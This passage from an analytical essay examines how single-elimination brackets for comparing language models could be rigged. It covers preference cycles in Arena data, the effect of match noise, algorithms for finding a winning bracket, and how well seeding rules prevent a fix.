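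Arena's ranking can't contain cycles, though, so agreement with it can't settle whether the cycles were real. A better test is whether they recur. Huang and colleagues used some of the tables to predict the others, first with fitted Bradley–Terry scores and then with each pair's own win rate, which can represent any cycle. If the same cycles recurred, the win rates should have predicted better, but the Bradley–Terry scores did slightly better with both judges, even with the most cyclic tables included. Pair win rates are noisier estimates, so this test could miss small recurring cycles. Some of the team's other checks were less reassuring, and with GPT-5 as judge they flagged two of the eight categories as likely poor fits for the Bradley–Terry model.

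Results from Arena itself support the same conclusion. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. Statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes almost no better than those that don't.

Bradley–Terry scores make one systematic error, which is to underestimate how often a model beats a weaker one from the same family. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the logarithm of the odds was 1.37 times what the scores predict, which turns a 70% chance of winning into 76%. This widens the stronger model's lead without reversing any result, so it creates no cycles. A developer that has entered two versions of a model could still use it, because the old version is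 a safer first opponent for the new one than the scores suggest.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives examples from an older set of Arena votes that violate statisticians' stricter conditions for orderly preferences. But GPT-4 beat each of the other selected models more than half the time, so it would have won any bracket whose matches followed those majorities.

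*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reports "cyclic information" in 15,001 Arena votes on 32 models. The term includes models beating each other in a circle, but also any other case where the odds around a loop of models don't multiply to 1, which the Bradley–Terry model requires. This can happen even when every result fits a single ranking. The paper also notes that pooling votes from different prompts and people can create cyclic patterns.

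Werewolf looks the most orderly of the games. Its full data contain no cycles, and when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resampled the data at full size, the samples contained only 0.047 cycles on average. Their poker results come close to a cycle among strong models. Claude Opus 4.5 won 48% of its matches against o3 and 59% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Sonnet and o3 split their matches evenly. A slight edge for Sonnet over o3 would complete the cycle. Each pair played 200 sessions of 100 hands, and if a match is one session, each rate has a margin of error of about seven points, which is too wide to tell whether the cycle exists.

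Cycles arise more easily when an organiser decides each match on several criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output as voters. Using three voters for each pair of models, it finds cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. This count is generous because it includes a subject if any one of the twenty possible sets of three measures produces a cycle.

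Combining different tasks doesn't always produce a cycle. Eight models played chess, poker and Werewolf, the three games in Game Arena. Ranking one model above another when its published rating is higher in at least two of the games gives a strict order, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at the top and GPT-5 mini at the bottom. A developer that can choose the criteria probably has a better chance of creating a useful cycle than of finding one in pooled results.

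### How noise weakens a fix

When Hays, Li and colleagues wrote *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), the first-ranked model on Arena beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. If one vote decided each match between models this close, even the best bracket would do little to help the favourite.

In the eight-model example, suppose the expected winner of each match wins with probability p. In its best bracket, x has to beat two weak a's to win its half, which happens with probability p². a1 wins the other half with probability p², and x then beats it with probability p. If a1 fails, a b reaches the final instead, and x beats it with probability 1 − p. Altogether, x's chance of winning the knockout is

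p²[p³ + (1 − p²)(1 − p)]

This is 61% at p = 0.9 and 24% at p = 0.7. At p = 0.5 it is 12.5%, or one in eight, the same as for every other model.

An organiser can make matches more reliable by collecting more votes per match. If each vote goes to the better model with probability 0.58, the majority of 25 votes picks it about 79% of the time, and the majority of 101 votes just under 95%. The table compares x's chance in its best bracket with its average chance over all 315 brackets, which is its chance under a random draw.

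| Expected winner wins each match | x under a random draw | x in its best bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 58% (one vote) | 12.9% | 15.9% |
| 70% | 12.2% | 24% |
| 79% (25 votes) | 10.5% | 36% |
| 90% | 7.4% | 61% |
| 95% (101 votes) | 5.5% | 77% |
| 100% | 2.9% | 100% |

With one vote per match, fixing the draw gains x three percentage points. With 101 votes per match it gains x more than 70, but this takes 707 votes across the seven matches. More reliable matches help an honest knockout, because they leave a bad draw as the main risk to the best model, but they help a fixer just as much. If an evaluator responds to complaints about luck by adding votes to each match, without changing who controls the draw, a rigged bracket will more reliably produce the result the fixer wants.

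Noise can also eliminate a model that has a winning record against every opponent, as GPT-5.2 had at poker. Its win rates against each opponent ranged from 57% to 76%, so its chance of winning three matches in a row would be between 19% (0.57³) and 44% (0.76³). With matches of that length, GPT-5.2 would be more likely to lose the knockout than to win it under any bracket.

### Moving the odds without a cycle

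When match results are uncertain, the bracket matters even if the models have a strict order of strength. An equivalent form of the Bradley–Terry model gives each model a positive weight, and a model's chance of winning a match is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. Take four models with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. On the 400-point scale, the strongest leads the second-strongest by 50 points and the weakest by 241. The heavier model is always more likely to win, so there are no cycles.

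If model 3 starts against model 1, it wins that match with probability 3/4. In the other match, model 4 beats model 2 with probability 2/3. Model 3 then wins the final with probability 3/7 against model 4 or 3/5 against model 2, so its chance of winning the knockout is

3/4 × (2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 3/5) = 0.364

The same calculation for the other brackets gives:

| Round one | Model 4 wins | Model 3 wins |
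|---|---|---|
| 3 against 1, 4 against 2 | 41.9% | 36.4% |
| 3 against 2, 4 against 1 | 48.8% | 29.6% |
| 3 against 4, 2 against 1 | 40.6% | 27.9% |

The choice of bracket can change model 3's chance of winning by 8.5 percentage points. Model 3 does best when it plays the weakest opponent first and model 4 has to beat model 2. Model 4 is still more likely to win in all three brackets. In this example, a developer can improve its preferred model's chance but can't make it the most likely winner. The developer could do that if the pairwise results formed a suitable cycle.

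The effect shrinks as the models get closer. If four models are spread evenly over a gap of about 56 points, which corresponds to a 58% win rate, the second-strongest wins 27.5%, 26.7% or 25.5% of the time, depending on the bracket. A gain of two percentage points is hardly worth the risk of getting caught, though a developer that entered many such knockouts might disagree.

### Knowing the results before the draw

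A developer that runs its own comparison can get a win table by first playing a round robin and keeping the results private. Eight models make 28 pairs, so 101 judgements per pair come to 2,828, less than a third of the number Arena-Lite needed for its main experiment. That many judgements cost little when the judge is a model.

The noise that affects the matches also limits how far the developer can trust the table. If each judgement favours the better model with probability 0.58, a table built from 25 judgements per pair will have the wrong winner for about six of the 28 pairs. If the eight models really have a strict order, the e(1 − e) formula predicts that this table will still show about nine cycles on average, all of them false and therefore useless for fixing a bracket. With 101 judgements per pair, the table would have one or two wrong entries and about three false cycles.

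Huang and colleagues prove how much data is enough to avoid this. In their setting, every comparison goes the right way with the same probability p, and the majority decides each pair. As the number of models n grows, the whole table is almost certain to be right if the number of comparisons per pair is somewhat above

4 ln n / ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

If the true order is strict and p is not too close to one half, a table built with somewhat fewer comparisons than that number will almost certainly contain a false cycle. At p = 0.58, the formula gives about 320 comparisons per pair for eight models and 460 for twenty. At p = 0.7, twenty models need only about 70. These figures are rough guides because the theorem describes large fields. The first half of the theorem also holds when the true table contains cycles, so enough testing removes the false cycles and leaves the real ones for a fixer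 to use.

The developer doesn't need every entry to be right to fix the bracket. In the eight-model example, x's best bracket depends on only seven of the 28 results: x's matches against the four a's, and a1's matches against the three b's. The results among the b's don't matter, and neither does which of the weak a's advances to meet x. After a rough first round robin, the developer could test only those seven pairs further.

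Outsiders can build win tables too, because some platforms publish their data. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released their complete game records, and anyone planning another event with the same models could start from those. Arena also publishes votes, but Hays and colleagues put the typical number at only tens to hundreds per pair. In the data behind *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the 32 models left after filtering form 496 pairs, and only 74 of those had at least 100 decisive votes. A fixer could fill the gaps with predictions from Bradley–Terry scores, but those predictions can't reveal a cycle.

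The table also has to come from the task that the knockout will use. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the chess ratings with 1325 points but finished near the bottom at poker. A judge model adds more variation, since it may give different answers when rerun. Pokharel and colleagues tested three judge models on cases of homelessness and emergency medicine. Llama's choices contained the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen's rankings agreed best from one run to the next, which is the consistency a developer would want when planning a bracket from earlier results.

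Who has such a table depends on who ran the earlier tests, which for the chess exhibition was Kaggle. A company that only sponsors an event may know no more than the public. But a public leaderboard often shows which models are weak, and a favourite needs weak early opponents when there are no cycles to exploit.

### Finding the bracket

Aziz and colleagues proved in 2014 that the tournament fixing problem is NP-complete, settling a question that had been open for several years. They translated a type of logic puzzle into a win table so that the favourite has a winning bracket exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for fixing every tournament would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

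NP-completeness describes how the work grows with the size of the field in the worst case, so it reveals little about any particular tournament. According to Wang and colleagues, a puzzle with N variables becomes a table of up to 64N models, which means even a modest puzzle can turn into a knockout with thousands of entrants. NP-completeness doesn't prevent someone from fixing a knockout of eight or sixteen.

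A program can avoid trying every bracket by working up from small groups. For each set of four models, it records which of them could win a knockout among those four. For each set of eight, it tries all 35 ways of splitting the set into two fours. A model can win the eight if, in at least one split, it can win its own four and beats a model that can win the other. Sixteen models contain 1,820 sets of four and 12,870 sets of eight, so the program examines about 460,000 splits instead of 638 million brackets.

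Better algorithms need about 2^n steps for n models, times a factor that grows much more slowly. Kim and Vassilevska Williams found the first of these in 2015, and later researchers reduced the memory it needs. For 16 models, 2^n is 65,536, which is trivial for a laptop. For 32 models, it is about 4.3 billion, which is still manageable, even though there are about 10^26 possible brackets. For 64 models, it is about 1.8 × 10^19, which makes this kind of exact search impractical.

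These methods assume that the result of each match is certain. When only win probabilities are known, the fixer wants the bracket that gives the favourite the best chance, and a program can also find this for sixteen models. There are 6,435 ways to split the field into two halves of eight. The halves don't affect each other before the final, so for each split the program can choose the best of 315 arrangements for each half separately. In total, it checks about four million arrangements. In larger fields, the fixer may have to settle for a good bracket without proof that it is the best.

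Two papers from 2026 examine which features of the favourite keep the search manageable as the field grows. Wang and colleagues show that having few wins is one such feature. A winner must beat at least log2 n models, so a favourite with only five wins cannot win in a field of more than 32, and the 2^n algorithm can handle smaller fields.

A favourite with few losses is harder to handle, because the field can then be very large. Wang and colleagues prove that if fewer than log2 n models beat the favourite and it has a winning bracket, then it has one that eliminates at least one of those rivals in every round until none are left. Suppose a winning bracket has a round in which rivals remain but none is eliminated. The favourite would beat every model that loses in that round, so the organiser can skip the round, let its winners play on in one half of the draw, and let its losers hold their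 own knockout in the other. The favourite still wins its half and then beats the losers' champion. Repeating this repair removes all such rounds. The program can then first work out the relatively few matches that eliminate rivals, and fill in the rest of the bracket afterwards.

Liu and colleagues extend this work, but they also show that the problem stays hard for two classes of results table. In the first, removing one other model, or one match result, would take the favourite out of every cycle. In the second, neither the models the favourite beats nor those that beat it have any cycles among themselves. Both classes contain some difficult large tables, but also many easy small ones. The eight-model example belongs to the first class, since x is in no cycle once a1 is removed, yet it takes only a few lines to solve by hand.

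Earlier research that Liu and colleagues summarise is more relevant to language models. It shows that the search is fast, even in a large field, when only a few results contradict a strict order of strength. Evidence from Arena suggests that most pooled model comparisons fit this description. Such tables are easy to search, but they also tend to contain few favourites that the right bracket could save from losing.

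Seeding rules don't make the search much harder. Manurangsi and Suksompong prove that the problem remains NP-complete with seeds, and give an algorithm that finds a valid winning bracket, if one exists, in about the same 2^n steps.

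## What seeding rules forbid, and when they stop the fix

Seeding rules do little to slow a fixer's search for a bracket that makes a chosen model win, but they can rule out every such bracket. In the eight-model example, seeding the two strongest models is enough to stop x from winning. With other sets of models, the same rule still lets a fixer make a much weaker model win, or stops a model that loses to only one opponent.

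### The standard rule and stricter versions

Seeds are numbered by rank from 1, and the standard rule keeps the highest apart for longest. Seeds 1 and 2 are in opposite halves of the bracket, so they cannot meet before the final. Seeds 1 to 4 are in separate quarters, so they cannot meet before the semi-finals. Seeds 1 to 8 are in separate eighths, so they cannot meet before the quarter-finals, and so on. Manurangsi and Suksompong call a bracket valid if it meets all these conditions. The unseeded models can go in any of the remaining places. The number of seeds is a power of two and at most half the field, because when half the models are seeded, every first-round match already pairs a seed with an unseeded model.

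Eight models can be arranged in 315 different brackets. With two seeds, three of the other six models join seed 1 in its half, which can happen in 20 ways. Each half has three arrangements, so 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 of the brackets are valid. With four seeds, each seed starts against one of the four unseeded models, which gives 4! = 24 sets of first-round matches. Either seed 3 or seed 4 then shares a half with seed 1, which doubles the count to 48 valid brackets.

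Some organisers allow less choice. The World Snooker Championship has 32 players, 16 of them seeded. If the top four seeds all reach the semi-finals, seed 1 must play seed 4 and seed 2 must play seed 3. Similar conditions apply in earlier rounds, so organisers can choose only which unseeded player each seed meets first. With eight models and four seeds, this rule leaves 24 possible brackets.

The strictest rule sets every place in the bracket by rank. *Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024) gives the usual version for eight players, in which 1 plays 8 and 4 plays 5 in one half, and 2 plays 7 and 3 plays 6 in the other. If the higher-ranked player always wins, the two ranks in every match add up to 9 in round one, 5 in the semi-finals and 3 in the final. Only one bracket satisfies this rule, so whoever produces the ranking also chooses the bracket.

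| Rule | Brackets for 8 models | Brackets for 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| No seeds | 315 | 638,512,875 |
| Two seeds | 180 | 340,540,200 |
| Four seeds | 48 | 59,875,200 |
| Eight seeds | (same as four) | 1,935,360 |
| Snooker rule, half the field seeded | 24 | 40,320 |
| Every place fixed by rank | 1 | 1 |

Seeding two models rules out fewer than half of the possible brackets. With sixteen models, even the strongest form of the standard rule leaves a fixer almost two million brackets to choose from.

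The men's tennis tour uses more than one of these rules. Under ATP's *The Competition* (2025), a chapter of the tour's rulebook, a 32-player draw with eight seeds follows the standard rule exactly. Seed 1 goes on the top line and seed 2 on the bottom line. Lots assign seeds 3 and 4 to the two places reserved for them, and seeds 5 to 8 to their four. The chart for 64 places is stricter because it puts seeds 13 to 16 in the same eighths as the top four, where the standard rule would also allow seeds 9 to 12.

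Chess.com's description of the seeding in the 2025 Kaggle chess exhibition fits more than one rule. If the rule was only that the top four seeds each started against one of the bottom four, with the top two in opposite halves, Kaggle had 48 brackets to choose from. If the rule also fixed the first-round pairings, so that first played eighth, second played seventh and so on, Kaggle had two.

### Honest seeds in the eight-model example

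Seeds are honest if they follow the models' real results. In the eight-model example, seeding by wins makes a1 the first seed and one of the b's, say b1, the second.

b1 then has to be in the half without a1. Only a1 or another b can eliminate a b, so a b always wins that half. If x is in the same half, it fails to reach the final. If x is in a1's half, the best it can do is reach the final and lose to a b. The nine brackets that x could win without seeds all have the three b's together in a1's half, which the rule forbids, so x wins none of the 180 valid brackets.

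Honest seeding stops this fix, but the organiser can still influence which model wins. The next table shows how many valid brackets each leading model wins, with b1, b2 and b3 as seeds 2, 3 and 4 where the rule needs them.

| Rule | Valid brackets | a1 | b1 | b2 | b3 | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No seeds | 315 | 216 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Two seeds | 180 | 114 | 21 | 18 | 27 | 0 |
| Four seeds | 48 | 36 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
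| Snooker rule | 24 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Every place fixed by rank | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With each stricter rule, the organiser can fix the bracket for one fewer model, and only the strictest rule guarantees that a1 wins. With two seeds, a developer can still fix the bracket for any of the b's.

The seeds don't always gain from the rule either. Under a random draw, a1's chance of winning falls from 68.6% without seeds to 63.3% with two seeds. Moving b1 to the other half makes x, the only model that beats a1, more likely to land in a1's half. With four seeds, b1 cannot win. A b can win only if x eliminates a1 in round one, and x then loses its semi-final to seed 3 or seed 4. b1 would therefore have to beat both of the other b's, which no model in a cycle of three can do.

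An outside auditor with the win table could do the same count for a larger field, because Manurangsi and Suksompong's algorithm for finding a valid winning bracket also counts how many valid brackets each model wins.

All of this assumes that every match goes as the table predicts. If the expected winner of each match wins only with some probability, x keeps a chance, and the organiser can look for the valid bracket that makes it largest. The best results for x are:

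| Expected winner wins each match | No seeds | Two honest seeds | Four honest seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 15.9% | 15.1% | 13.6% |
| 70% | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| 79% | 36% | 18% | 7% |
| 90% | 61% | 13% | 2% |
| 95% | 78% | 8% | under 1% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Honest seeding removes most of what a fixer could gain when matches are reliable. It makes little difference when one vote decides each match between close models, because the fixer has little to gain anyway. An evaluator who adds votes to make a knockout less random should therefore also seed the bracket.

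With two seeds and matches at least 70% reliable, the best valid bracket for x leaves its opponent in the final to luck. In x's half, x starts against a weak a while a1 plays b2. In the other half, b1 plays b3 and the two remaining weak a's play each other, so one of them is sure to reach the semi-final and needs one upset there to reach the final. x's most likely route to winning is to beat a1 in the semi-final and then meet that weak a in the final.

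### Kings with two seeds and with four

Without seeds, a king that beats at least half of the field always has a winning bracket. Manurangsi and Suksompong show that with only two seeds, a king may have no winning bracket even if it beats everyone but one.

Suppose x beats every model except z, and only y beats z. If y and z are the top two seeds, they cannot meet before the final, so z always reaches it. Model x cannot win the knockout because it would have to beat z. This holds for any field of at least four models and any number of seeds.

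This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose that in a field of eight, x beats y, y beats z, z beats x, and all three beat the other five models. Each of the three has six wins, so they tie for first, but there are only two top seeds. Without seeds, each of them wins 105 of the 315 brackets. If the tie-break makes y and z the top seeds, y and z win 90 valid brackets each and x wins none. When x is in y's half, x eliminates y and then loses the final to z. When x is in z's half, z eliminates x and then loses the final to y.

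In the eight-model example, the rule shuts out a model that would come fifth in a round robin, which is a point in its favour for an evaluator worried about weak favourites. But in the three-way tie, the rule shuts out one of the three best models, and no bracket can prevent this. A developer of y or z would gain from this without changing the draw.

A winning bracket is much easier to guarantee for x if x is one of two seeds. Manurangsi and Suksompong prove that in this case a seeded king has a valid winning bracket whenever it beats at least n/2 + 1 models, one more than it needs without seeds.

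The proof adapts the round-by-round method for kings, in which a's (models that x beats) first eliminate as many b's (models that beat x) as they can. The organiser must also keep the two seeds apart. A model that beats a seed takes the seed's place in the bracket, so the organiser treats it as the seed from then on. In every round, x plays an unseeded a. If x beats at least n/2 + 2 models, or if the a's can eliminate at least two b's in the round, then at least n/4 + 1 a's survive, so x again beats at least one more than half of the remaining models.

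The hard case is when x beats exactly n/2 + 1 models and only one of the a's can beat a b. Only n/4 a's then survive. If the second seed is an a that can't beat a b, the organiser pairs it with a leftover b, which wins and becomes the second seed. From then on, the second seed is either a b or the one strong a. This helps x, because the rule then puts that model in the half where x needs the b's and the strong a to be.

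The extra win is necessary. In the eight-model example, x has four wins, exactly n/2, and can win the bracket only if a2, a3 and a4 are in its half. If x and a3 are the two seeds, the rule puts a3 in the other half, so x cannot win. If x also beats b3, it has five wins and can win the bracket with a2, a4 and b3 in its half and a1, a3, b1 and b2 in the other. In that bracket, x beats every model in its half, a1 wins the other half, and x beats a1 in the final.

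But an honest ranking would not have produced that pair of seeds, because a3 has only one win. If the second seed is a1 or one of the b's, all nine of x's winning brackets remain valid.

With four or more seeds, a king that beats every model but one may have no bracket it can win, even if it is one of the top two seeds. Let x and z be the top two seeds, with z the only model that beats x. Let the third seed, y, be the only model that beats z, and let y lose to everyone else. Seeds can't meet in round one, so y faces a model other than z and loses. No remaining model can beat z, so x can't win.

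This proof also needs a strange ranking that puts a model with a single win third, when such a model would finish last or close to it. But the proof does show that a high seed doesn't guarantee a strong model a winning bracket. Manurangsi and Suksompong also prove that such exclusions become rare in large fields with enough upsets.

### Superkings and ultrakings

A superking may beat very few models, but every rival that beats it loses to at least log2 n of those models. With two seeds, there is always a valid bracket that a superking wins, whether or not it is a seed. The organiser can use the same construction as without seeds, as long as the two seeds don't meet before the final.

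Manurangsi and Suksompong show that this is always possible. If x is a seed, it beats at least two models in every round before the final, so it can play one that isn't a seed. If x is unseeded and beats one of the seeds, it plays that seed. If both seeds beat x, the only problem is that the seeds might be the last two models left to pair. Each seed loses to at least two a's, so the organiser can avoid this by matching one seed against an a in place of another b.

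Two seeds can give little protection, even against a fix for the model that came last in the round robin. In the sixteen-model example, the superking x beats only a1 to a4, each of which beats all eleven b's. The a's have the most wins, so honest seeding makes two of them the seeds, say a1 and a2. The bracket can still have x beat a1 in round one, then a3, then a4, and finally a2, which comes through the other half. In each round, the a's that aren't playing x eliminate b's as before.

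Four honest seeds stop the fix, because all four a's are then seeds, one in each quarter of the bracket. x needs two wins to get out of its quarter but can beat only one model there, the a. Manurangsi and Suksompong's proof for larger fields is similar, except that x is one of the top four seeds and the other three are a's. A superking that beats only log2 n models can then beat only log2 n − 3 of them before the semi-finals, but needs log2 n − 2 wins to get there.

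They therefore define a stronger condition. A model x is an ultraking if every model that beats x loses to at least n/2 of the models that x beats. For any number of seeds, there is a valid bracket that an ultraking wins.

The proof only needs to cover the case of n/2 seeds, since fewer seeds mean fewer restrictions. Suppose k of the seeds are b's. At most n/2 − k of the a's can then be seeds, so every b loses to at least k unseeded a's. The organiser can therefore pair each seeded b with a different unseeded a that beats it and, by the same counting argument, each unseeded b with a different seeded a that beats it. After round one all the b's are out and x beats everyone left, so x wins however the rest of the bracket is arranged.

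The number n/2 can't be lower. If x and n/2 − 1 a's fill all the seeds, and every unseeded model is a b, then x must play a b in the first round and loses.

The eight-model example has an ultraking if a2, a3 and a4 beat all the b's instead of losing to them and every other result stays the same. Model a1 still has six wins and loses only to x. Models x, a2, a3 and a4 now tie on four wins each, and each b has two. If there are four seeds, a1 gets the first, and the four tied models compete for the other three.

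If x is unseeded, the seeds are a1 to a4. In round one, three of them eliminate the b's and the fourth loses to x. Since x then beats everyone left, it wins all 48 valid brackets. If x is seeded and a4 is not, x wins only the 12 valid brackets in which it starts against a4. In the other 36, x loses to a b and a1 wins the bracket. Without seeds, x would win 144 of the 315 brackets and a1 would win 162.

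x's developer should therefore hope to lose the tie-break. a1's developer has more reason to complain, since a1 is the top seed and beats everyone but x, yet it has no winning bracket if x is unseeded. Adding honest seeds doesn't steadily push the result towards the model with the most wins. In a field of sixteen, an ultraking can finish ninth in the round robin, behind eight seeds that it beats, and win every valid bracket.

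### Rules stricter than the standard one

Manurangsi and Suksompong leave open how much a fixer could still manipulate the outcome under the snooker rule or the seeding of the Grand Slam tennis tournaments. The Grand Slams have 128 players and 32 seeds, and also keep seeds 9 to 12 out of the eighths of the bracket that contain the top four. Later theory has mostly studied other questions. Suksompong's August 2024 tutorial repeats the results for the standard rule and lists other formats, real-world data and fairness as future directions, but not stricter seeding. *An Exercise in Tournament Design* (2024) studies a different constraint, that certain matches must take place. Two 2026 studies, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Liu and colleagues, let the organiser use any bracket.

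A small example suggests what such research might find. Take eight models with four seeds:

- Seed 1 beats everyone except seed 2.
- Seed 2 beats everyone except one model, y.
- y and another model, w, each have five wins. Both lose to seed 1 and beat all four unseeded models. w beats y but loses to seed 2.

y and w tie for third place. Under the standard rule, the order of the two doesn't matter, because the organiser can put y in either half. In 24 of the 48 valid brackets y eliminates seed 2 and seed 1 wins. In the other 24, seed 2 wins. Under the snooker rule, the third seed always shares a half with seed 2. If y is third, seed 1 wins all 24 valid brackets, and if y is fourth, seed 2 wins all 24. The stricter rule takes the decision away from whoever makes the draw and gives it to whoever breaks the tie.

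The closest evidence on how well strict rules work comes from simulations of sport. Russell and van Beek (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Seeding Manipulations and Their Prevention*, measured how often lower-ranked players beat higher-ranked ones in American college basketball and Grand Slam tennis. They used these rates to generate random win tables and ran a program to check which teams an organiser could make win. In one version, the organiser could use any bracket. In another, rank fixed every place in the bracket, but the organiser could shift each team's rank by one. The table shows how often a team in a field of sixteen had a winning bracket, averaged over 100 win tables.

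| Team's rank | Basketball, any bracket | Basketball, places fixed by rank | Tennis, any bracket | Tennis, places fixed by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 88% | 100% | 89% |
| 4 | 95% | 68% | 99% | 87% |
| 8 | 95% | 20% | 99% | 55% |
| 12 | 82% | 11% | 93% | 23% |
| 16 | 32% | 0% | 54% | 11% |

Seeding rules that set each team's place left most of the weak teams with no way to win, while the strongest were nearly as well off as before. An evaluator would want this result, and it is more favourable to seeding than the worst-case theorems. But the protection depended on setting nearly every part of the bracket. In simulated 64-team basketball tournaments, the teams were split into four pools of sixteen and placed by rank within each pool. When the organiser could choose which teams went into which pool, a team ranked eighth in its pool had a winning bracket in every win table. When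 the rules also set the pools, it had one in 17% of win tables.

Russell and van Beek also studied an organiser who knows only the win probabilities. In the basketball simulations with sixteen teams, choosing the bracket freely raised the fourth-ranked team's chance of winning by 9.2 percentage points over a fair seeding. Shifting the teams' ranks, when rank determined each team's place in the bracket, raised it by 2.9 points. For the top team, the gains were 11.9 and 1.7 points. They found these brackets with a quick approximate method, so a more thorough search might find larger gains. They recommend fixing places by rank where possible, but concede that a completely fixed bracket is sometimes undesirable.

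The percentages probably overstate the danger for language models. Russell and van Beek drew each result separately from the upset rates, which gives tables with many cycles, while pooled comparisons of models seem to contain few. With fewer cycles, fewer weak models would have a winning bracket, even in a free bracket. The gap between the free and the fixed bracket is more relevant to model evaluation. So is the finding that an organiser who could move each team by only one rank still had a winning bracket for a fifth of the eighth-ranked basketball teams.

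## Who assigns the seeds, and how often seeding fails to protect

With seeds assigned honestly, no valid bracket lets x win the eight-model example, but that result covers only one win table. In very large fields with many upsets, seeding almost never prevents a fixed bracket. It helps more often in small fields, as long as nobody with a stake in the result assigns the seeds.

### Random results in a large field

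Manurangsi and Suksompong study win tables that chance fills in. Each pair of models has its own win probability, and the pairs are independent. Chance decides each entry once. After that the results are certain, and the organiser sees the whole table before making the draw. Suppose every model has at least probability p of beating any other, with

p ≥ 160 ln n / n

Then, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, every model in the field has a valid winning bracket, even when half of the models are seeds.

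The proof builds the bracket from the second round backwards. If the favourite x is unseeded, the organiser first ignores the seeds and finds a bracket that x wins among the n/2 unseeded models. *Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2021) proves that such a bracket almost certainly exists. To build it, the organiser picks one strong model that x beats for each round, and forms groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on around these models. In the small groups, the chosen model beats every other member, and in the three largest it is a superking, so either way it has a winning bracket within its group. The favourite then meets the group winners in order, starting with the smallest group.

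The organiser uses this bracket from round two onwards. In round one, each unseeded model has to eliminate a seed, and the seeds have to be in places that the rule allows. The organiser puts seeds 1 and 2 in opposite halves, seeds 3 and 4 in the two quarters that still have no seed, seeds 5 to 8 in the four eighths without one, and so on. Each seed needs a section with at least one unseeded model that beats it, which is easy to find while the sections are large. At the last step, n/4 seeds each need a different opponent that beats them, and only n/4 unseeded models are still free. Manurangsi and Suksompong sharpen a theorem of Erdős and Rényi on random graphs to show that such a matching almost certainly exists.

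If x is a seed, the organiser pairs it in round one with an unseeded model that it beats, and the rest of the proof needs only small changes. Whether or not x is a seed, every other seed loses in round one. Such a bracket would attract attention, but the theorem doesn't rule out less conspicuous ones.

The formula is far too demanding for any real model knockout. p can't be more than 1/2, because two models can't both be more likely than not to beat each other. But the formula's minimum for p is 41.6 with eight models and 10.4 with 64, and it stays above 1/2 for every power of two below 4,096, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to fields of 8 or 64. With 4,096 models, the weakest would need a 32% chance of beating the strongest. On Game Arena's chess leaderboard, 1,325 points separate the first model from the last, which gives the last about one chance in 2,000 of beating the first. A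 field with that spread would need about eight million models for the theorem to apply.

The factor 160 comes from the method of proof, and the real threshold is probably much lower. But the general form of the bound can't be improved, because if p is much smaller than ln n / n, the weakest model may beat fewer than log2 n others on average, which is too few to win a knockout.

Simulations suggest that the effect can begin in small fields. In Russell and van Beek's basketball tables, with a free bracket, the lowest-ranked teams had a winning bracket 32% of the time in fields of 16, 87% in fields of 32 and every time in fields of 64. Fixing every place by rank, with shifts of one rank allowed, removed this growth. Under this rule, a team ranked eighth in its pool of sixteen had a winning bracket in 20% of the 16-team tables and 17% of the 256-team tables. This is consistent with the theorem,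 which covers the standard rule. That rule leaves the organiser more brackets to choose from as the field grows, whereas a completely fixed bracket always has exactly one winner.

### Real records and stored results

Manurangsi and Suksompong call pure coin-flip tables "clearly unrealistic", since entrants usually differ in strength. In *Empirical Evaluation of Real World Tournaments*, Mattei and Walsh (2016) found no support for the coin-flip model in twelve seasons of English and German football or in the lifetime records of leading tennis players.

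In the tennis data, Rafael Nadal had a winning record against every other player, so he would have won any bracket. Mattei and Walsh left him out and counted the brackets that each of the next sixteen players would win. Thirteen of the sixteen won at least one of the 638,512,875 possible brackets, including John Isner, who won 25. Roger Federer, Novak Djokovic and Andy Murray together won 99.7% of the brackets.

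These counts ignore seeds, but they give a rough idea of whom seeding would stop. With eight seeds, about 0.3% of the brackets for sixteen players are valid. If these were a random sample of all brackets, Isner would keep an expected 0.08 winning brackets, so probably none, while Milos Raonic, who won only 0.19% of all brackets, would keep about 3,600. Valid brackets are not a random sample, so the true numbers could be quite different. Still, a favourite with little chance under a random draw can have thousands of winning brackets left after seeding.

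Whether random upsets help a fixer also depends on when the matches are played. If the organiser plays each match afresh, a lucky result in the preliminary tests may not happen again. Some evaluations look up stored results instead, as the LLM Swiss Round simulations did. A lucky win in the stored data then repeats as reliably as a deserved one, so the organiser can build a bracket around it.

### Four models, counted exactly

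A field of four is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a coin flip decides each of the six results in the win table, and the organiser then sees the table and draws the bracket to help a favourite, x.

With a free draw, x has a winning bracket in 13/32 of tables. It beats all three opponents with probability 1/8, and then it wins every bracket. It beats exactly two of them, a and a′, with probability 3/8. In that case it has to meet one of the two first while the other eliminates b, the model that x can't beat. This works unless b beats both a and a′, so the probability is 3/4. A model with fewer than two wins can't win two matches. The total is

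1/8 + 3/8 × 3/4 = 13/32

With two seeds, the rule forbids one of the three brackets, namely the one in which the seeds meet in round one. If the organiser picks the seeds at random, each bracket is equally likely to be the forbidden one. When a and a′ both beat b, which has probability 1/4, x has two winning brackets and keeps at least one. When only one of them beats b, which has probability 1/2, x has a single winning bracket and keeps it two times in three. The total is now

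1/8 + 3/8 × (1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 11/32

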